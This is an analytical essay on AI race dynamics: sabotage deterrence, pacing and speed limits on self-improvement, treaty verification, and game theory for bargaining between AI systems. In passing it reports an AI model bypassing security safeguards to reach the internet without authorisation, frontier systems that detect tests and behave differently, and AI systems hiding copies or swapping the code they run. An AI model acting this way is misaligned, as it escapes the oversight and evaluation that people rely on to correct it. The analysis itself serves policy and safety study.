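Suppose the leader values success at 10, the attempt costs 1, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. Trying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so the leader goes ahead. If protecting the project and replacing damaged equipment raise the cost to 3, trying is worth −1 and the leader holds back. Sabotage can therefore deter a bid if it is very reliable or makes the attempt expensive enough. A leader that expects success to bring world domination may value it at much more than 10, and then even a 5 percent chance could seem worth taking.

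Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. Early, limited sabotage would show a rival how alarmed others were, and could push it towards less risky research methods. They also doubt that any state would carry on whatever the consequences once it saw how far its rivals were prepared to go.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, raise the problem of attribution, since the victim of a cyberattack may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the fear of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur is. Attribution could still matter after an attack, because a victim that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it. A smaller state could exploit this by attacking one superpower's data centre and letting that superpower suspect the other.

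RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is gloomier about the same incentives. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will usually be enough, but in this model both countries carry it out, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the model less stable.

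### Actors with little to lose

Because MAIM threatens the project itself, it could in principle work against an actor that has no cities or army. A company with a large data centre has a lot to lose, though a foreign attack on the data centre would also be an attack on the country where it is located. The company's own government has much safer options, such as sending inspectors or cutting off the electricity.

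A small group with downloaded or stolen weights is much harder to deter. Its servers could fit in one room and a copy of the weights on a few disks, so a state might not be able to find a target to threaten. Its members also may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that deterrence won't work against terrorists, and would instead prevent them from getting advanced chips and dangerous models. It is too late to restrict access to Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, because its weights are already public.

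MAIM is also harder to apply to states with weak AI industries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia has little frontier AI of its own for others to threaten in return, so deterrence under MAIM is much less mutual for Russia than for the United States and China.

### How states have behaved so far

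Governments have not acted as if they expect a rival's AI to destroy them. OpenAI has publicly set a date for automating AI research, and no government is publicly known to have threatened to sabotage the company over it. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described the competition between the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* as barely controlled and constrained only by money and physical supplies. If the threat of sabotage were already holding either country back, it should have been among the constraints he listed.

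Rendall and colleagues attribute part of this to disbelief. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

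States' disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. This shows alarm at a senior level, but not a plan to attack. Gunitsky also says he has seen almost nobody in his field study how a threat to the whole species would affect world politics.

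Role-playing exercises offer a little more evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Players don't have to live with the results of a war, so the game is better evidence of which options occur to people than of how often real leaders would choose them.

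Some recent research proposes ways to make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to keep operating through a conflict, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. A rival would gain less from attacking an industry that could recover. Their proposal is nearly the opposite of the advice to leave projects vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

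Patell and Guest ask how a leader could make such assurances believable. It could promise publicly not to threaten other countries' survival, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But a state that could dominate the world might not care about its reputation, and a fine that seems enormous today could be trivial to an economy that AI had made vastly richer. Its leaders could also change, or become more aggressive as their power grew. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more practical when rivals are unsure about America's strength and intentions, or expect its advantage to be temporary. In the numerical example, the leader would only have to bring the weaker state's estimate of the danger below one in three.

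Threats can also be part of a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its members use force against a superintelligence project after all diplomacy had failed. It gives narrowly targeted airstrikes as an example and says attacks should stop as soon as the threat is gone. Countries that signed would know in advance what could bring an attack, while a country that refused would face the same threat without having agreed to the rules.

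## Agreements among developers and states

Many people at AI companies would accept a slower race if their competitors slowed down too. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compares Anthropic and OpenAI to players in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. An agreement can give them that assurance only if each side can tell whether the others are keeping it. It also has to survive competition from developers who never sign.

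### Promises between companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a company that meant this would have a low e (enmity towards rivals), since it wouldn't much mind losing, and it would take more precautions. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to success. It has not publicly invoked the clause, even though other companies have repeatedly overtaken it.

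Later safety policies contain clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

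A second unsafe model adds little danger only if the same people would do the same harm with either one. If each unsafe model had an independent 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the risk would be 10 percent with one model, 19 percent with two and about 27 percent with three. When several companies have clauses that let them lower their standards in response to an external actor, one such actor can give all of them a reason to do so.

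### Calls for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safety work and defences can keep up. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

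Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly to create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge helps in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rivals' senior scientists want a slowdown has less reason to assume those rivals would refuse one.

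Pachocki then argued in *An Alien Mind* for safety bars that all developers would share, so that every company would have to meet the same standard before going further. On September 12, Amodei set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
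3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind partly because of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

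Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could watch a model during training, before any test report is published. Bank supervisors work similarly. Anthropic adopted this step at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But evaluators can report only what they see, and a company that invites them voluntarily can restrict what they publish. For example, METR's findings on Anthropic's research speed were published with much of the key evidence redacted.

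Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed a slowdown. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and that the US government soon called the whole thing a hoax.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

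The accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

The accord is a weak way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so competitors may never learn that an audit found a serious fault. The accord doesn't oblige signatories to stop or slow down at any level of capability. The six signatories don't include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer. Regular audits could still catch careless mistakes, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

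### A speed limit on self-improvement

On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh points out that they would cover models a company uses only internally, which can be stolen or go wrong just as released ones can. A government agency or a government-licensed third party would test the models, and the government could block training runs as well as releases.

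The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, but it can still use the model for safety and security work in that time.

A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. The table shows the number of days from one generation to the next, assuming no progress happens during the wait.

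| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 months | 182 | 196 | 272 |
| About 3 months | 91 | 105 | 181 |
| About 1 month | 30 | 44 | 120 |

A 90-day wait makes a six-month cycle about 1.5 times as long and a one-month cycle about four times as long, so it slows an intelligence explosion far more than it slows ordinary research. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. It could also release a series of small improvements, none big enough to count as a significantly more capable model.

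Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humanity is six AI generations from losing control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that loss by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months. Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if others do too. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

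Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These fixes are beneficial because stolen weights can wipe out a developer's lead.

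### Limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

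OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity takes few resources to measure, and models don't reach a top score on it as they do on many tests.

Perplexity misses much of what makes a system dangerous. A developer can make a system more dangerous by adding tools, training the model further on practical tasks, or running ten thousand copies, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. If a good score brought restrictions, developers would also have a reason to score badly, and making a model predict worse is easy. An evaluator would need to test the original model on text the developer hadn't seen.

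Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. But OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

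Amodei also wants capability thresholds, but he would have a qualified agency enforce them. In September he also suggested a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because a company can pass them by making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. However, inspectors could measure compute more easily than capabilities. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework left these methods for a government body to develop with the companies it would be evaluating.

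### Antitrust and the leaders' advantage

Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. An agreement to delay dangerous AI has a better purpose, but good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

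Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support because of antitrust law. Altman has said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Both can be right, because a company may invite evaluators or delay its own model without asking anyone, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a competitor on how fast to improve their products. If Congress imposed the same delay on both companies, complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

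Another objection is that pacing protects the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Equal waiting periods would tend to keep companies in their present order. Smaller companies would be exempt from the wait, but a challenger would lose the exemption just as it caught up with the leaders. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's restraint, since its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and AI stocks had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to give the decision to a public agency, but it doesn't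 reduce the danger.

### Talks between governments

ABC News describes several levels of international agreement that Amodei would like to see. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter an attack. The comparison works less well for verification, because satellites can't track software improvements as they did missile silos.

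The United States and China have taken only early steps toward an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, American officials could use such a channel to explain that the attack was an accident and help stop it. The channel wouldn't help until somebody noticed the attack, and a government that had ordered an attack could use it to lie.

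In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). He and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The Chinese account of the talks referred to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it. Nothing made public so far limits how fast either country may develop AI.

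Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a compact through that group of large economies. The United States and China are both members, so a compact could cover most of the world's frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, isn't a member.

### A treaty with compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft treaty goes much further than any of these proposals. It would halt frontier development, rather than pace it, until the world could continue safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

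The treaty's limits on cluster size and training compute support each other. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper training limit of 10^24 operations. It could reach 10^22 in 18 days, but that would produce only a weak model by today's standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the upper limit to train.

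Better methods would gradually weaken these limits. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after five years 10^24 operations would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10^26 do now. The draft therefore also bans research into such methods, which means policing ideas as well as hardware. The treaty couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded. A cluster of 18 such chips, the minimum for running the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro at full speed, would be just large enough to require registration. The draft acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

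### How inspectors could check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it in 1972. Patell and Guest split verification for AI into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the systems they know about follow the rules and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about.

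States could begin with a register of chips. A treaty could require the few companies that make advanced AI chips to report each chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors would then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). Sampling would not reveal unregistered chips, whether smuggled in or made in a secret factory.

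Inspectors would next visit data centres to count the chips, see how they are connected and check whether the electricity supply matches the declared equipment. Satellite images and power company records could help them find undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 chips would be hard to hide for long because it draws about 13 megawatts, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes use on average. Sixteen chips, however, use so little power that someone could run them in a basement.

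Inspectors who visit a developer can see what equipment it has, but they would have to monitor workloads to learn how it is being used. The developer could keep a tamper-resistant log of its computations, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts on their own machines to check that the results match. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, since large training runs need fast links. But some forms of training consist mostly of having a model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A country might also refuse to show inspectors computations that would reveal military or commercial secrets.

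Software research is even harder to monitor. A developer could use an approved model to invent better training methods, and inspectors would see only an AI system answering questions and writing code. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, the most important violation might not involve a forbidden training run.

Whistleblowers could report what can't be learned from the machines. A treaty could protect them, pay them and offer them asylum. Whistleblowing would work best against a company with hundreds of researchers, and less well in a country that watches its scientists closely. It could fail completely if AI systems did the research and only a few loyal people knew about it.

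Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If registration, inspection, workload monitoring and whistleblowers each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, they would catch 94 percent of violations. But a secret site with unregistered chips would escape all of these checks except whistleblowers, unless inspectors found the building. The chance of catching such a site would therefore be closer to 50 percent.

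### Showing restraint

Inspectors can establish what a country is doing now, but its rivals also want to know what it will do once it is far ahead in AI. Promises from a country that is growing stronger are hard to trust because it could break them once it has more power, which is known as the commitment problem. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it wouldn't use such a lead to threaten another country's survival.

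Sacrifices made in advance are weak evidence of future restraint. Suppose a peaceful country would sacrifice up to 5 units of value to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive country would also want to avoid the attack, and would hope to gain another 20 units from conquest later. It would therefore match any sacrifice the peaceful country was willing to make, and its rivals couldn't tell the two apart. The same is true of sacrifices that a country makes every year regardless of how it acts. By this reasoning, Anthropic's six-week delay is useful for safety but doesn't prove that Anthropic would hold back if it had a decisive lead.

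A refundable deposit works better. The country could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its promise. If the assets were worth 25 and conquest would bring only 20, the country would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. But a country with superintelligence might gain far more than it had deposited, or be strong enough to take the assets back.

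The most reassuring option would be to make the abuse impossible. Developers could train their systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse any order to attack it. Patell and Guest propose writing this into model specifications, which set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. But developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train them away. A rival would have to verify that the model passed its tests and that nobody had changed it afterwards.

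The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of systems. A system could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same restriction, but this would make it harder for people to correct a mistake in the original. The same method could also lock in a dictator's goals. Hardware that limits what a chip can do might avoid some of these problems, though Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. Even with such hardware, a harmless-looking research system could invent a weapon that works without AI.

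Patell and Guest suggest combining several imperfect measures. Private assurances are easy to give, so they are weak evidence on their own. Regular talks can still show whether a government's aims are changing, and give it a chance to learn how its rivals see it. The United States has also accepted limits in return for safety before. At points in the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even where this made them less suited to winning a war.

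### Developers who don't sign

Every agreement so far has left someone out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Even so, most countries do not have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might also keep the number of dangerous developers small, but even one such developer may be too many in this threat model.

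A developer outside the agreement can keep building while the members wait. Suppose each generation takes six months to build, and the members are six months ahead of an outsider that never waits. With a 90-day wait, the outsider gains 90 days per generation and catches up after about two generations, or 18 months. With a 14-day wait, it needs about 13 generations, or seven years. With the short wait, the members lose their lead slowly, but they also have little time for safety work.

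The outsider in this example is as fast as the members and learns nothing from them. A slower outsider would take longer to catch up, if it ever did. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei thinks that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. His view is most plausible if the members can slow the outsider too.

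Chip export controls are meant to increase America's compute advantage over China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the advantage rose from 7 times to 11 times, as Anthropic hopes, then under Davidson and Houlden's central assumption about compute, a step that took fully automated research six months in America would take about 25 months in China instead of 19. American companies would then have much more room to slow down together.

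This calculation ignores theft, distillation and published research, which have helped keep released Chinese models only about three months behind. Controls on new chips also do not affect existing chips or stop an American company from hiding its best system. They may make an agreement harder to reach, because China has little reason to accept inspectors if it expects the United States to keep it weak whether or not it signs.

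Members could instead offer chips as a reward for joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Only countries that registered their chips and admitted inspectors could buy more. The United States would have to be willing to sell chips to a rival, and China would have to trust that the supply would continue. If China learned to make enough advanced chips of its own, the offer would lose most of its value.

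Restricting access to models also slows outsiders. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until the software that detects misuse improves. The pause also hinders distillation, so it could leave Chinese followers further behind. But if every member of an agreement held back its best models, customers might turn to outsiders, who could spend the revenue on catching up. The public would also know less about what the members had built.

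A short delay before release can help defenders without withholding a model permanently. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an American executive order of June 2026 set a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. Neither period would have been enough for the open-source maintainers who still had thousands of unfixed flaws after seven months. The review also can't delay a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

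Developers and states can build shared defences without the consent of an actor outside their agreements. The June order also provides for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. If such a body collected flaws from several developers, it could remove duplicates, send the most urgent ones to maintainers first, and pay people to write and test the fixes. Countries that disagree about limits on AI could still cooperate on this, because they all gain when the software they share becomes safer. They could also cooperate on watching for new diseases and stockpiling masks.

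Governments would also have to give up exploiting the flaws they learned about through the clearinghouse. Their spy agencies use unrepaired flaws to break into foreign networks, and might prefer to use these too. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also attract thieves. The clearinghouse could limit the damage by telling each maintainer only about flaws in its own software, and by waiting to publish the details until most users had installed the fix.

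## Bargaining between AI systems

A government can't prove that it will keep its promises once it is much stronger. An AI system might be able to, because the other side could examine its program before making a deal and see how it will act. Some researchers hope this would let AI systems reach and keep agreements that people can't. The idea comes from a branch of game theory about computer programs that can read each other's code.

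### Programs that read each other

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both players are self-interested, they both defect and get 1 point each.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2 points. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1. When both submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program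 to papers from the 1980s.

Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Rival laboratories would not write identical code, so their systems could not cooperate this way.

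### Cooperation without identical code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the test for identical code with mathematical proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length. One of them defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Opponents can't exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that they will cooperate.

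If two programs each cooperate only when they can prove that the other will cooperate, both will cooperate, provided they can search long enough for a proof. This is counterintuitive because each program seems to need the other to commit first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95 percent guessed that both programs would defect. The result follows from Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, one can write a sentence that means "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Verifying it leads the programs to cooperate, which makes it true, and a proof of finite length can contain the whole argument.

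The trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, looks friendlier but does worse. By the same logic, two trusting programs with long searches each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. A trusting program with a short search is easy to exploit. If it checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't prove that even a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets nothing.

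Critch and colleagues left open what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that the suspicious one defects and the trusting one cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. Researchers needed four years to settle this single game between two programs a few lines long, so predicting how two real AI systems would treat each other could be very hard.

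The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method in 2019 that needs no proofs. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. The 5 percent chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and both programs cooperate. A player who always defected against this program would get 3 points 5 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise. That averages 1.1 points, less than the 2 points each player gets from mutual cooperation.

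*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the method to games with more than two players. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulating programs and proof-searching programs can also cooperate with each other, so two developers wouldn't have to choose the same method.

### What a deal is worth

AI systems that can keep a deal still have to agree on its terms. Suppose two AI systems are competing for resources worth 100 units. The stronger one would win a conflict with probability 0.7, and the conflict would destroy 20 units. The winner takes the remaining 80, so the expected value of conflict is 0.7 × 80 = 56 for the stronger side and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for the weaker. A deal would save the 20 units, and if they share that saving equally, the stronger side gets 66 and the weaker gets 34.

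The table shows what happens as one side pulls ahead and could win with less destruction.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Units destroyed | Value of conflict | Deal with the saving shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 56 and 24 | 66 and 34 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 81 and 9 | 86 and 14 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 and 1 | 98.5 and 1.5 |

In the last row, the stronger side gains only half a unit by making a deal, so it would rather fight if checking the other side's program used up one unit. Bargaining can therefore help a lot before one side is far ahead, but hardly at all afterwards.

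The best time for developers to agree to share may be before anyone knows who will lead. If two developers each have an even chance of ending up with 98.5 units or 1.5, each can expect 50 on average. Agreeing to 50 each would give them the same average without the risk. A developer already confident of winning has no such reason to share.

An early deal also has to hold after the balance of power shifts. A side that accepted 66 units when its chance of winning was 0.7 could get about 98 by fighting once its chance reached 0.99. This is the commitment problem that makes promises between states hard to believe, and a program solves it only if the owner can't rewrite the program later. An actor working in secret can't make an early deal, because nobody knows there is anyone to bargain with.

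### Merging two systems

The most thorough way to keep a deal is to leave nobody who could break it. In a merger, two AI systems build a successor together, hand over everything they control and shut down. The successor pursues a weighted mix of their goals:

successor's goal = w × first system's goal + (1 − w) × second system's goal

The weight w depends on bargaining power. Suppose each system's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its share, so every doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction. A successor with w = 0.66 would then divide the 100 units 66 to 34, as in the deal above.

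If satisfaction instead grows in direct proportion to the share, every unit adds more to the successor's goal when it goes to the first system, so that system gets all 100. The second system would have to insist that the agreement specify the division of resources, not just the weights.

Each side would also have to check that the successor had the right goals and that the other side hadn't kept a copy of itself running in a hidden data centre. If the two systems ran the defences of rival countries, their merger could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, and a mistake in its goals would be very hard to correct.

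### Showing the code that runs

Reading another program's code is useless if a different program makes the decision. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for a case in which each player can secretly swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. The stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

Testing the other side's system doesn't solve this, because the system could behave well on every test and differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

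Hardware might help verify that an AI system is running the code both sides examined. A chip could sign a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, and an inspector could compare this with the fingerprint of the examined code. The inspector would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and make sure that no other machine could override the program's decisions.

Even the right code may not reveal much, because nobody can yet prove from a model's weights what it will do. A rival could run the system and watch what it does, as in Oesterheld's method, but it would need the weights, which developers guard closely. The two sides could instead send their models to a neutral site, where each could simulate the other, but the site would be a very attractive target for thieves.

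Partial knowledge of an opponent may sometimes be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs that received only a hint about which opponent they faced. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the hint removed. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80 percent sure of facing a program they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it.

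Programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency. Programs that required only 50 percent certainty needed much less, 0.14 if the hint was about behaviour and 0.07 if it was about the code. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, which all came from a known list, whereas a rival state could submit a program that isn't on any list.

### Commitment races

Two sides may also have different ideas of a fair deal. In the example with 100 units, equally sharing the 20 units saved by not fighting gives 66 and 34, while dividing all 100 in proportion to each side's chance of winning gives 70 and 30. Suppose the stronger system commits to the second rule and demands 70, while the weaker one commits to the first and demands 34. Their demands total 104 units. If neither can back down, they fight and can expect 56 and 24, so they lose 20 units between them because of a disagreement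 over 4.

Kokotajlo explained in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) why capable systems might make such commitments too soon. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. An agent that cares only about consequences gives in to commitments it already knows about, so its rival has an incentive to commit first, even before thinking carefully. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

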